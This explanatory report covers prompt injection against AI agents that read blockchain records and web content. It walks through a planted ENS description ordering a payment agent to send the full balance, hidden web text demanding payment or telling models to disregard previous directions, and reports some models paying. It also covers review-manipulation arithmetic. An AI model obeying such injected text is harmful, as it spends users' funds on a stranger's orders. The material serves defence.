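# Security of AI agents that read blockchains and other public data stores

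## Background: how agents read public data and act on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a cryptocurrency wallet. Agents read a lot before they act, and much of what they read comes from places where strangers can write, such as the web. GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs, lets account holders comment on public projects. Blockchains are public ledgers to which anyone can add a record for a fee, and many of those records can include text. In this report, a "public data store" is any collection of data that strangers can write to and agents read.

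A language model receives text written by strangers in the same input as its user's request. It may follow that text as an instruction, or rely on it when it is false. If the agent also controls a wallet, either mistake can lose money, which is seldom recovered on a blockchain.

### Blockchain terms

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each hold an identical copy of, with no bank or other central party in charge. *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), explains how the copies stay identical. The computers group new entries into blocks, link each block to the one before it with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the block's contents), and follow a common procedure to agree on which block comes next. Changing an old entry would break every later link.

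Ethereum is one of the largest blockchains that can run programs. An Ethereum address works like an account number and consists of "0x" followed by forty hexadecimal digits. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret key to an address. The ledger records the balance, and the key allows it to be spent, so any program that can use the key can spend the money. A transaction is a signed order that changes the ledger. A smart contract is a program that is stored on the blockchain and runs when a transaction calls it.

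A token is a unit of value that a smart contract tracks in a table of who owns how much. USDC is a token that the company Circle issues and redeems for US dollars, so 100 USDC is worth about $100. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a token whose units are all distinct. It often represents a picture or a membership, and its record commonly points to a file with a title and a description. Whoever creates a token chooses its name, and whoever creates an NFT can write its description. These free-text fields accept any words, while other fields accept only a number or an address. "On-chain text" refers to all such wording, both on the blockchain and in the files that its records point to.

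Ethereum addresses are forty hexadecimal digits long and hard to remember, so the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people register names such as alice.eth and attach records to them. The address record holds the address where payments to that name should go. Text records can hold almost anything else, such as a description, a website or a social media handle. ENS is a set of smart contracts, and the owner of a name controls its records.

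No one on Ethereum has the authority to reverse a transfer the way a bank can reverse a card payment. Once the network has settled on a block, the sender cannot cancel a transfer in it, and normally only the holder of the recipient's key can send the money back. There are exceptions, such as Circle's ability to freeze USDC at an address, but a freeze does not by itself return anything to the payer. Romandini and colleagues list this among the risks of letting an agent handle transactions, since a small ambiguity in a request can lead to a wrong transaction and the loss may be lasting.

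### What people use blockchain agents for

Romandini and colleagues classify these agents by what the user gives them. A conversational agent gets a question, such as how much ether (Ethereum's own currency) the user holds, and normally only reads data. An instruction-following agent gets a command, such as to swap one ether for USDC on the exchange Uniswap, and turns it into a transaction, often with a confirmation step before any funds move. A goal-directed agent gets an objective, such as a good return at low fees, and keeps trading towards it while watching the market.

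The survey includes ten representative systems. The four goal-directed ones all manage portfolios or trade. Two of the others let shoppers ask where a food product came from, and another, AgentDAO, turns a plain-language request into an executable proposal for a DAO (an organisation whose members govern it through smart contracts). The survey also describes agents that summarise such proposals for members who don't have time to read them.

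These jobs differ in how much text written by strangers the agent must read. An agent that reports a balance needs only a number and could skip every free-text field on the blockchain. An agent that summarises proposals has to read their text. Trading agents fall somewhere in between. CryptoTrade, one of the four, combines on-chain data with financial news written by other people.

Some of these systems include checks. In one that Nguyen and colleagues built in 2024, a first component rewrites the user's request more precisely, another narrows down the list of tools, a planner decides which to call, and a validator reviews the plan before calling them. The validator is a language model, like the planner, so it may share the planner's weaknesses. The user also approves transactions in an ordinary wallet program, a step that does not depend on a model.

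In 2025 the survey called goal-directed agents largely experimental. Commercial products have since moved towards giving agents their own wallets. BlockSec (2026), a security firm that promotes its own agent software, reports that the US exchange Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026.

### Paying alice.eth

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay 100 USDC to alice.eth from a wallet that holds 1,000 USDC. The owner of alice.eth has set an address record and a free-text description for the name. The agent should send the money to the address in the address record and should not let the description affect what it does.

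The user's request sets the address record apart from the description. The address record is no more reliable, since the name's owner writes both and can change the address to any other whenever she likes. But by naming alice.eth as the payee, the user let her decide where these 100 USDC go. If she has moved to a new address, an agent that pays the new address has done what the user wanted. The user did not let her decide the amount, the number of payments, or whether any other account gets paid.

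A dishonest owner can collect the 100 USDC that the user meant to pay anyway, but if the agent also acts on the description, she can try to take all 1,000 USDC.

### The agent cycle

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex works from the inside, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* does the same for programs that use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The products differ, but the cycle is the same, and a payment agent of the same build would go through it like this:

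1. The agent's software puts together the context, which is all the text that the model receives when it decides. At this point the context holds the developer's instructions, a description of each tool (one looks up names, one sends tokens) and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a structured request for the lookup tool, with "alice.eth" filled in. Nothing has happened yet. The model runs nothing itself; the software around it does.
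3. The software runs the lookup and gets back the address record and the description.
4. The software appends this result to the context and sends the whole, now longer, text to the model.
5. The model outputs a request for the sending tool, with a recipient, an amount and a token. The software has the wallet sign the transaction and submits it to the network.
6. The software appends the confirmation, and the model, queried once more, produces a closing message to the user where it might have produced another tool request. That ends the cycle.

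The description entered the context at step 4 although it wasn't needed for the payment. The programmer who wrote the lookup tool made it return both records, perhaps in case someone needed them later. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the developer's specification of the tool and the result, never the tool's code. Unless the specification or the result explains where each field came from, the model has to guess.

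The description also stays in the context. Bolin explains that Codex keeps the conversation history when the user sends a new message, and that each prompt is an exact beginning of the next one, which saves money by letting the provider reuse earlier computation. In a payment agent of that design, if the user later asks to send 50 USDC to somebody else, Alice's description is still in the context for that payment. Because a context cannot grow forever, Codex eventually replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Whether a stranger's sentence remains depends on how the software or the model condenses the text.

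### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the context, software converts it into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. (These are unrelated to blockchain tokens.) The developer's instructions, the user's request and Alice's description become parts of a single sequence. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, then the one after it, and so on until the answer or the tool request is complete.

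The sequence does carry labels. Bolin lists four message roles (system, developer, user and assistant) in descending order of the weight the model should give them. In Anthropic's documented interface, a tool result goes back to the model inside a message with the user role, in a block marked as a tool result. So Alice's description arrives in the same kind of message as the user's own words, with a mark to tell them apart. Training can teach a model to respect such marks, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

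Older software had a similar problem and solved it. Many websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so visitors could type fragments of commands and get the database to run them. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for such commands. Parameterised queries fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff not to expect the same fix for language models. He argues that a model has no separate input for data and only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

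The argument shows that a model's ability to tell instructions from data is a matter of degree and comes with no guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. It does not show that the ability must be weak, since a system that only predicts tokens could still learn to make the distinction very well, just as it learns grammar. The evidence so far is consistent with this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and that the defences being tested reduce the risk without removing it. It adds that the underlying studies use different agents, attacks and measures of success, so it is hard to say how large the reduction is.

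### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers can exploit all this through indirect prompt injection, in which they place text in material the agent reads rather than in the user's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea; until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker typed into the chatbot directly. The two kinds are instruction injection and data injection. In instruction injection, the model treats data as a command and abandons the user's task. For example, Alice's description might contain an order to send her the whole balance, and the agent sends it. In data injection, the agent keeps to the user's task but relies on a false claim or a forged record. The description might falsely state that a charge will take 90% of any transfer to this name, so the agent sends 1,000 USDC to make sure Alice receives 100.

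The user loses the same sum either way, but a defence that catches the order may well miss the notice, because the notice contains no instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes instruction injection, in which the model mistakes the attacker's text for part of its instructions, from data injection, in which the model mistakes it for trusted data. The paper defines trusted data as data that the tool or the agent generates by its own logic. That definition fits forgeries best, such as a description laid out to look like an extra line of the lookup tool's own output. The notice about the charge doesn't need to imitate anything, as long as it is convincing. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "judgment manipulation" and attributes the difficulty of stopping it to the agent's need to read data in order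 to decide anything. Here, "data injection" covers both forgeries and plain falsehoods.

Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on real products as well as on their own test applications. One product was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could, from the browser's sidebar, read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page influenced the chatbot even when the user could not see them. An attacker can also send instructions directly, for example in an email that an assistant will process, or leave them on a website or in a code repository for a system to retrieve. An ENS description is similar to the website case, because the owner writes it once and any agent that looks up the name may fetch it.

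The products they attacked in early 2023 have changed many times since, but their comparison with older computer security has held up better. They wrote that processing retrieved text can amount to running a program that somebody else supplied. David C concludes that a designer should assume the damage could be as bad as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the agent that pays Alice, this means assuming that a stranger could use its sending tool and its 1,000 USDC.

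### Untrusted by default

The Security Alliance (SEAL), a not-for-profit organisation of blockchain security specialists, publishes a collection of guides intended to give development teams a single place to find good practice, according to its *Introduction to the Frameworks*. In the chapter on AI, *Prompt Injection Defenses*, by munamwasi, jubos and masterfung, applies the general lesson to wallet agents, governance assistants and smart contract tools. Its rule is to treat inputs from on-chain data and community proposals as "untrusted by default", because an injected prompt can lead an agent to build the wrong transaction or mislead people voting on a proposal. Roughly, text is untrusted when its writer has no authority to direct the agent, whether or not the text is true.

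The guidance is brief and based on practitioners' judgement, not on a test. The agent cycle illustrates the reasons for it. *AI Security*, the overview to the same chapter, notes that a language model receives instructions and data in the same format, so any input can influence what it does, and that agents with wallets often take irreversible actions.

The words "by default" matter because a complete ban on untrusted data would stop the agent from reading the address record it needs to pay alice.eth. With a default, someone can allow a specific exception, such as letting the agent use this record to set the recipient of this payment and for nothing else.

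An agent can also follow the rule without suspecting every instruction it reads. The index that SEAL's *Security Frameworks* provides for language models opens with instructions for AI assistants about which file to fetch first and how many to fetch at a time, and with a request that answers name the framework and link to it. These lines are harmless and probably useful, and many websites now have similar ones. They are still a stranger's instructions in a public place, and whether a model should follow them depends on what the user asked for and what authority the writer has, not on the wording alone.

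## Who can write to a public data store, and what that proves

A stranger can attack an agent through a public data store only by writing something there that the agent will read. To judge whether a store can carry an attack, a designer needs to know who can write to it, what writing costs, which fields accept free text, and which agents read those fields. The table gives short answers for the main stores on blockchains and for three elsewhere. (ERC-8004 is a standard for public directories of AI agents. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a public catalogue.)

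| Store | Who can write | Cost to the writer | Free text | Agents likely to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token names | Whoever creates the token | Network fee | Name and symbol | Wallet assistants, trading agents |
| ENS text records | The name's owner and anyone the owner authorises | Registration and network fees | Nearly all of it | Payment agents that look up a name |
| NFT metadata | The creator and whoever controls the linked file | Network fee, sometimes hosting | Title, description, attributes | Wallet and marketplace agents |
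| Messages in transaction data | Any account, to any other account | Network fee | The whole message | Agents that explain or investigate transactions |
| ERC-8004 registration files | The registered agent's owner | Network fee, sometimes hosting | Name, description, service details | Agents looking for another agent to hire |
| ERC-8004 feedback | Any account except the rated agent's owner and operators | Network fee | Tags and a linked file | Agents comparing other agents |
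| Governance proposals | Depends on the DAO; often holders of enough voting tokens | Network fee and the price of the tokens | Title and body | Agents that summarise proposals or advise voters |
| GitHub issues | Any account holder, unless the project restricts it | Usually nothing | Title, body, comments | Programming agents |
| Package descriptions | Whoever publishes the package | Usually nothing | Description and instructions | Programming agents that choose or install software |
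| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors if the site takes comments | Nothing, or hosting | Nearly all of it | Browsing and research agents |

Cost keeps few attackers out. A DAO that requires voting tokens is the hardest store in the table to write to, and an attacker can usually buy the tokens. The stores differ more in whether the attacker can choose the victim. An ENS description reaches only the agents that look up that name, whereas a sender can direct a transaction message to any address, and the recipient can't refuse it. Many tokens can also be sent this way. An attacker can therefore put text into the history of a particular rich wallet and wait for its agent to read it.

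The last column is the least certain because it is based on the jobs such agents do rather than a count of what they read. A developer who runs agents under ERC-8004 says in the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum that agents read ENS text records, NFT metadata and the values that contracts return, but gives no measurements. Governance proposals may have few automated readers so far. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to September 2026, concludes that agents in governance remain "largely a blueprint".

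Attackers need free text to give orders in words, but they can deceive without it. In address poisoning, for example, an attacker gets a lookalike address into a user's payment history.

### Messages in Ethereum transactions

People were sending text to strangers on Ethereum long before agents had wallets. Every transaction has a data field, which normally holds instructions for a smart contract. In a transfer between two ordinary accounts, no contract uses the field, so the sender can write text in it. *Talking Transactions* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers Ethereum's transactions from July 2015 to February 2024 and reports about 5.2 million such transfers whose data field decoded as text. Removing meaningless strings left 867,140 messages. Of these, 422,387 contained natural language, and the rest held only items such as web links and wallet addresses. English appeared in 95.4%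 of the messages with natural language and Chinese in 4.4%.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the English and Chinese messages by topic, and people reviewed its output. By their count, about 46% of the English messages were requests about money, from people who had sent funds to the wrong address or wanted financial help. These 184,378 messages contained only 4,766 different texts, so most were repeats. Another 14% of the English messages promoted projects. In Chinese, by contrast, 44% of the different texts were social or emotional, including declarations of love and birthday wishes.

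Most of this was broadcasting, and only 4.5% of the addresses took part in a two-way exchange. A well-known address can attract many messages. In February 2025, a thief stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Xiong and colleagues report that the thief's address received more than 4,100 messages, including some from victims who wanted their money back and bystanders who wanted a share.

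Fees seem to have had little influence on the volume of message data. Ethereum charges for computing work and storage in units called gas, and an upgrade in late 2019 cut the charge for message data from about 68 units per byte to 16. At the lower rate, a 100-byte message adds 1,600 units, less than 8%, to the 21,000 that a plain transfer costs. Yet the volume didn't rise sharply until mid-2023, and the researchers suspect that social habits mattered more than price.

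The study didn't look for attacks on agents, and its data ends two years before Coinbase launched its agent wallets. But an agent that mistook data for commands would have trouble with this material even if none of it was written for agents, because much of it consists of requests to send money. Some of it consists of scam warnings, and the classification by topic doesn't establish which warnings are true.

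### Authentic, accurate and authoritative

Each of those messages carries a valid signature. A wallet computes the signature from the transaction and the secret key, and any computer can check it against the sender's address without learning the key. The check fails if anyone changes even one letter of the message after signing. A signed record is therefore authentic in the sense that we know which key was used to sign it, but we may not know who used the key, since people lose keys, share them and give them to programs.

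Through consensus, the computers on the network also agree on what the record contains and where it comes in the ledger. Before accepting a transaction, they check its signature and that the sender can pay, and run any contract it calls. They don't check what the words mean. If Alice's ENS description falsely claims that a charge will take 90% of any transfer, the network still accepts it.

A record is accurate if it is true. Consensus can settle only the facts that the ledger itself creates. For example, the address record of alice.eth is whatever the ENS contracts hold, and an account has 100 USDC on Ethereum if the USDC contract's table lists 100 for it. The computers that run the blockchain cannot check facts about the outside world, such as whether Alice is a baker or whether a token has a company behind it.

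A record is authoritative if its writer is allowed to direct the agent. This permission comes from the user, or from the developer whose rules the user has accepted, and never from the data store itself. For example, thousands of computers on a blockchain can agree on exactly what Alice wrote, but their agreement doesn't give her any authority over someone else's wallet.

The three properties are mostly independent. An unsigned web page can give the correct time. A user who asks her agent to pay "my landlord, alice.eth" has authority over the payment even if that name belongs to someone else. But an agent can't tell whether a writer has the authority to direct it without knowing something about who the writer is. Signatures are therefore useful for establishing authority, though far from sufficient.

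### What "untrusted" means

Two of the three properties work badly as tests for trusting an input. If accuracy were the test, the agent would have to judge whether a text is true before knowing how carefully to treat it, and that judgment is what a deceiver tries to influence. A true statement can also have an instruction attached to it. Nearly everything on a blockchain would pass a test of authenticity, including the attacker's own records.

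Authority is the better test because software can often apply it before the model reads the data. For example, the lookup tool can identify a string as the description of alice.eth and check that the user doesn't own that name. So untrusted input is data whose writer has no authority to direct the agent. The data may be true, but the agent must check it before relying on it for a sensitive action.

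Alice's address record is untrusted under this definition, but the user endorsed it as the recipient of the payment by naming alice.eth as the payee. An endorsement is an explicit decision to let a particular untrusted value serve a particular purpose. A sensitive choice may depend on a value only if the value's writer has authority over that choice, or if someone with that authority endorses the value for it.

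An endorsement may come with conditions. For example, a user can approve a recipient by naming it, while a price that triggers a large sale might need confirmation from a second source. Calling data "untrusted" means only that the design must include some such step.

### ERC-8004's three registries

When an agent hires another agent to translate, a signature can establish authenticity, but it can't show whether the candidate can translate or has cheated earlier customers. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard way to publish such information, and the standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries, each a smart contract.

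The identity registry gives every agent an NFT that links to a registration file. The file contains a name, a description and a list of services with the addresses other programs use to reach them. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version of the standard, suggests that the description cover what the agent does, how it works, what it charges and how to interact with it. An agent choosing which other agent to hire therefore has good reason to read this description, even though a stranger wrote it.

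The reputation registry collects feedback. According to Quicknode (2026), which runs a search site for the registries, a feedback record consists of a number, tags, the address of the rated service and an optional link to a longer file. Quicknode displays one such file on the blockchain Base, in which a reviewer gives an agent 99 for accuracy and describes in free text what the review covered. A later reader might use only the number, but any agent that fetches the file also gets the text.

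The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might redo the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a certain computation. Of the three registries, it comes closest to establishing accuracy, but in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working copy on the main networks of the blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026.

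According to the standard's security notes, cryptography ties the registration file to the on-chain agent but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The standard leaves those checks to reputation and validation, so the quality of the feedback matters a good deal.

### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two cheaper blockchains that run the same kind of contracts. They also fetched the linked files, recorded what each transaction cost, and looked for payments to the agents.

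| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file at all. Across the three chains, 56.9% of agents had a usable description, but more than three quarters of those agents used one of the fifty most common texts. The percentages for services are probably too high. The paper's abstract describes the services as live, but the researchers counted any service listed in a valid file, and a listed service may not respond.

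The number of registrations has kept growing. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 on 16 chains as of 1 September 2026. That count isn't directly comparable with the 173,473 on three chains in May, and it doesn't measure how many of the agents can do anything.

An agent's owner can't review it from their own address, but they can fund a new account and review it from there. Opening many accounts to pose as many parties is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues tested for this by tracing who first funded each reviewer, since a new account needs money before it can pay a fee. They flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source.

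A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because two strangers who withdraw ether from the same exchange may receive it from one address. But the pattern of the reviews makes coordination more plausible. On BNB Smart Chain, a single funder supplied 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback there. The method can also miss fakes because it excludes accounts first funded by a smart contract. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

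The study also presents evidence that doesn't depend on who funded whom. At least 98.7% of feedback on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made a USDC payment of the kind that agents use to buy services, so they can't have used one to buy the service they rated. They might still have used a free service or paid another way.

Even honest feedback is hard to interpret, since each reviewer chooses what the number stands for. Some give marks out of 5 and others out of 100, and on Base 730 records used the field for revenue. The contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction, which makes a plain average very easy to move. If an agent has *n* reviews with mean *m*, a new review of value *v* changes the mean to (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). To bring the mean to a target *t*, an attacker submits

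*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with a mean score of 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring its mean to zero. A cap of 100 on each review would prevent this, but one more perfect score would still raise the typical agent above 90. The median fee for a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

The standard warns against averaging everyone's feedback, and the contract's summary function makes the caller choose which reviewers to include. This helps only callers who know which reviewers to believe, and Xiong and colleagues report that the systems the standard anticipates for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Little money was at stake. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received 70 cents. The researchers did not examine whether the manipulation had caused losses. Manipulation could matter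 more where feedback affects credit. *guide · for judges & explorers* describes a demonstration on test networks in which the number of feedback entries helps set an agent's credit limit.

### Hard cases

Suppose the user's own ENS description contains an instruction to move her savings to a new wallet. She has authority over her agent, but the agent can verify only that her key signed the record. A thief may have used the key, or she may have written the text years ago for someone else to read. The agent should treat the instruction as untrusted until she confirms it through the channel where she normally gives instructions. She could also decide in advance to let the agent follow instructions in that record, accepting the risk that anyone who gets her key could then instruct the agent too.

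A price from an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto a blockchain, can't contain written instructions if the field accepts only numbers, but it can still be wrong. If a user asks the agent to sell her ether when the price falls below $2,000, a false price of $1,900 triggers the sale just as an injected command would. The price is untrusted because the oracle's operators have no authority over her wallet, but by making the request she has allowed the agent to rely on it for this one condition. Before selling, the agent can check that the price is recent and roughly matches one from another source.

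The case for trusting a value is stronger when an audited contract computes it. In an audit, specialists review a contract's code for errors, and the computers on the network all run the same code and compare the results. If the code is right, the arithmetic is too, but people may still be able to change the inputs. For example, some exchange contracts calculate a price from the tokens they hold, and a large enough trade can push that price up or down. The "writers" of such a value therefore include everyone who can change the inputs or replace the code. When a contract only stores text and returns it, an audit gives no reason to trust the text, because even an ENS contract with no errors returns Alice's description exactly as she wrote it.

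The last case is an agent that reads its own registration file, perhaps to find out which services it offers. If its owner has sold the registration, the buyer may have replaced the file. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a transfer clears the agent's registered wallet address, but the feedback stays with the agent's number, which the new owner can link to a different file. The buyer therefore acquires the seller's good reviews and can attach them to a different service. If the seller keeps running the old program, the file it reads as its own is now under the buyer's control. If the buyer runs the program instead, the buyer has authority over it, and anything the seller left in the file is untrusted.

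The agent therefore has to know who controls the file and whom it works for now. Checking the registered owner may not be enough. The proposed Ethereum standard *ERC-8217* would let a second NFT control an agent's registration. Transferring that NFT would transfer control of the agent without changing the ownership record in ERC-8004, so an agent that checked only that record would miss the transfer.

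## Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

Suppose the owner of alice.eth rewrites her ENS description as an order to send her the payer's whole balance. She has no access to the payer's agent or to the key of its wallet, and she doesn't know who will look up her name next. Her order can still take the money, in four steps:

1. A user asks an agent to pay alice.eth, and the lookup tool fetches the description together with the address record.
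2. The agent's software appends both records to the context, after the user's request.
3. The model takes the description for an order. It outputs a request for the sending tool, with Alice's address and all 1,000 USDC filled in.
4. The software has the wallet sign the transaction and submits it to the network.

The model makes its mistake at step 3, and the other steps work correctly. The tool request has the same format as a legitimate one for 100 USDC, and the signature is valid. Unless someone has set a rule about amounts or recipients, the software has no basis for rejecting the payment.

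The attack works only if all four steps succeed. A lookup tool that returns only the address record stops it at step 1. At step 3, the model may ignore the description or warn the user about it. An agent with no sending tool can't complete step 4, although it could still give its user bad advice.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe the same weakness in web agents with a short formula. At step *t*, the agent chooses the action

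*a*ₜ = *A*(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}.

Here *x* is the user's task, each *o* is an observation, such as a web page, and each earlier *a* is an action the agent has taken. The attacker can't change *x* but can write part of an observation, and that text can affect the next action and every later one.

### How often shopping agents obey

Wang and colleagues measured how often such attacks work on agents that shop online. They used a working test shop and placed their attacks only where ordinary reviewers and sellers can write, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The user's request was always harmless. The goals of the attacks included making the agent buy a product the user hadn't asked for, cancel an order or disclose personal information.

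The researchers ran two browsing agents, each with two models, through 156 of these cases three times. GPT-5, one of the two models, also judged whether each attack had succeeded, based on the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in about 91% of the runs they checked.

| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
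| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 42% | 23% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 37% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53% | 19% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 45% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. A model that resists attacks fairly well in one agent may therefore do worse in another, so developers have to test the whole system.

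These were shopping agents, and both models date from 2025, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a current trading agent with a wallet. They also don't measure only how often the agents followed instructions, because some of the attacks were biased reviews, which can mislead an agent about a product without telling it to do anything.

When the researchers put an attack in the user's own request instead, it succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differed, but it suggests that the agents gave less weight to text on a page than to the user's words, though still too much to be safe.

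Attacks worked best when the planted instruction was close to what the user wanted. In one test, the instruction was to buy a particular product. If that product was in the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. For a product from another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the instruction was to do something other than make a purchase, the attack succeeded in 6% of runs with BrowserUse and 28% with NanoBrowser.

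If payment agents behave similarly, an instruction to pay Alice more than the user intended is more dangerous than an instruction to pay a stranger, because the user has already asked for a payment to Alice and only the amount is wrong.

Another test separated the chance that an agent finds the planted text from the chance that it obeys it. BrowserUse carried out the attacker's purchase in 70.8% of runs when it started from the shop's homepage, and in 97.2% when the researchers started it directly at the planted text. If the agent obeys 97.2% of the time once it has read the text, it read the text in about 73% of the runs from the homepage (0.708 / 0.972). In the rest, it presumably got lost or gave up first.

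Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, because those agents will get lost less often. That follows only if more capable agents are just as easy to fool when they arrive, and newer models might not be.

The user may not notice an attack. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in less than a fifth. For example, an agent can buy what its user wanted but disclose her address while doing so, and checking that the order arrived won't reveal the disclosure.

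### Websites that ask agents to pay

Attackers have already published websites that try this on agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the research team at the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns. In one, the attacker built a documentation page for a fake Python library and filled it with search terms so that a programming agent looking for help would find it. The attacker claimed on the page that the programmer needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page included a card payment link and code for sending about 0.0012 ether to the attacker's address, and it displayed a made-up key after a payment.

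The attacker put the payment demand in two places where an agent would read it and a person normally wouldn't. It appeared in a block of text positioned far off the edge of the screen and in the page's structured metadata, which websites include to help search engines interpret them. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give metadata more weight than ordinary page text. The attacker also targeted people, by asking for the same payment on the visible page.

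Zscaler then built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on the page in a closed environment without real money. Zscaler tried the agent with 26 models, and four paid: two of Meta's Llama models (3.3 70B and 3.2 90B Vision) and two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Flash). That is 15% of models, which isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' percentages of runs. Zscaler doesn't give the number of attempts per model, so some of the other 22 might pay on another try.

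The models that paid may have made different mistakes. The hidden text contained instructions, but also a reason to pay that fitted the agent's work. A model that paid because it believed it needed the licence fell for data injection rather than instruction injection.

The only agents known to have paid were Zscaler's own, though the websites were real and Zscaler calls the result evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's Ethereum address had received larger payments than the page requested, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler also linked the attacker to ten GitHub repositories that pointed to similar websites. Amit Banker, the company's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attacker requested only a few dollars to stay within agents' usual spending limits.

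The other campaign imitated DeBank, a website where people track their cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for models to disregard their previous directions and rank the site as the official source. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

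### The confused deputy

An agent that pays the fake licence fee spends its user's money because someone with no right to that money told it to. Programs were misused in this way long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

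The customer presumably couldn't have overwritten that file directly, but the compiler could. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using. It used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its authority because someone who lacks that authority led it to do so.

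Hardy considers having the compiler check the file name and finds no good rule. Refusing every file in the home directory would block people with legitimate access to it. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new one appeared.

His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

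Similarly, a payment agent's software lets it spend from the wallet no matter whose words led to the request, so Alice doesn't need permission to spend the money if she can influence an agent that has that permission. A capability limited to this payment would let the agent send only 100 USDC, and only to Alice, even if the model treated her entire description as true.

The comparison isn't exact, because Hardy's compiler followed its code correctly and the customer put a file name where the compiler expected one. With a language model, the attacker can put a command in a field not meant for commands, such as a description. So the model can misidentify the kind of text it is reading, as well as whose authority to use.

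### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, someone took 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, without obtaining the wallet's key. The arrangement that allowed this had already caused trouble in March 2025.

Bankr runs a bot on the social network X that creates and sends tokens when people ask it to in ordinary English. When someone first uses the bot, it generates a wallet and links it to their X login, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Grok answers people publicly from its own X account, so it received a wallet too.

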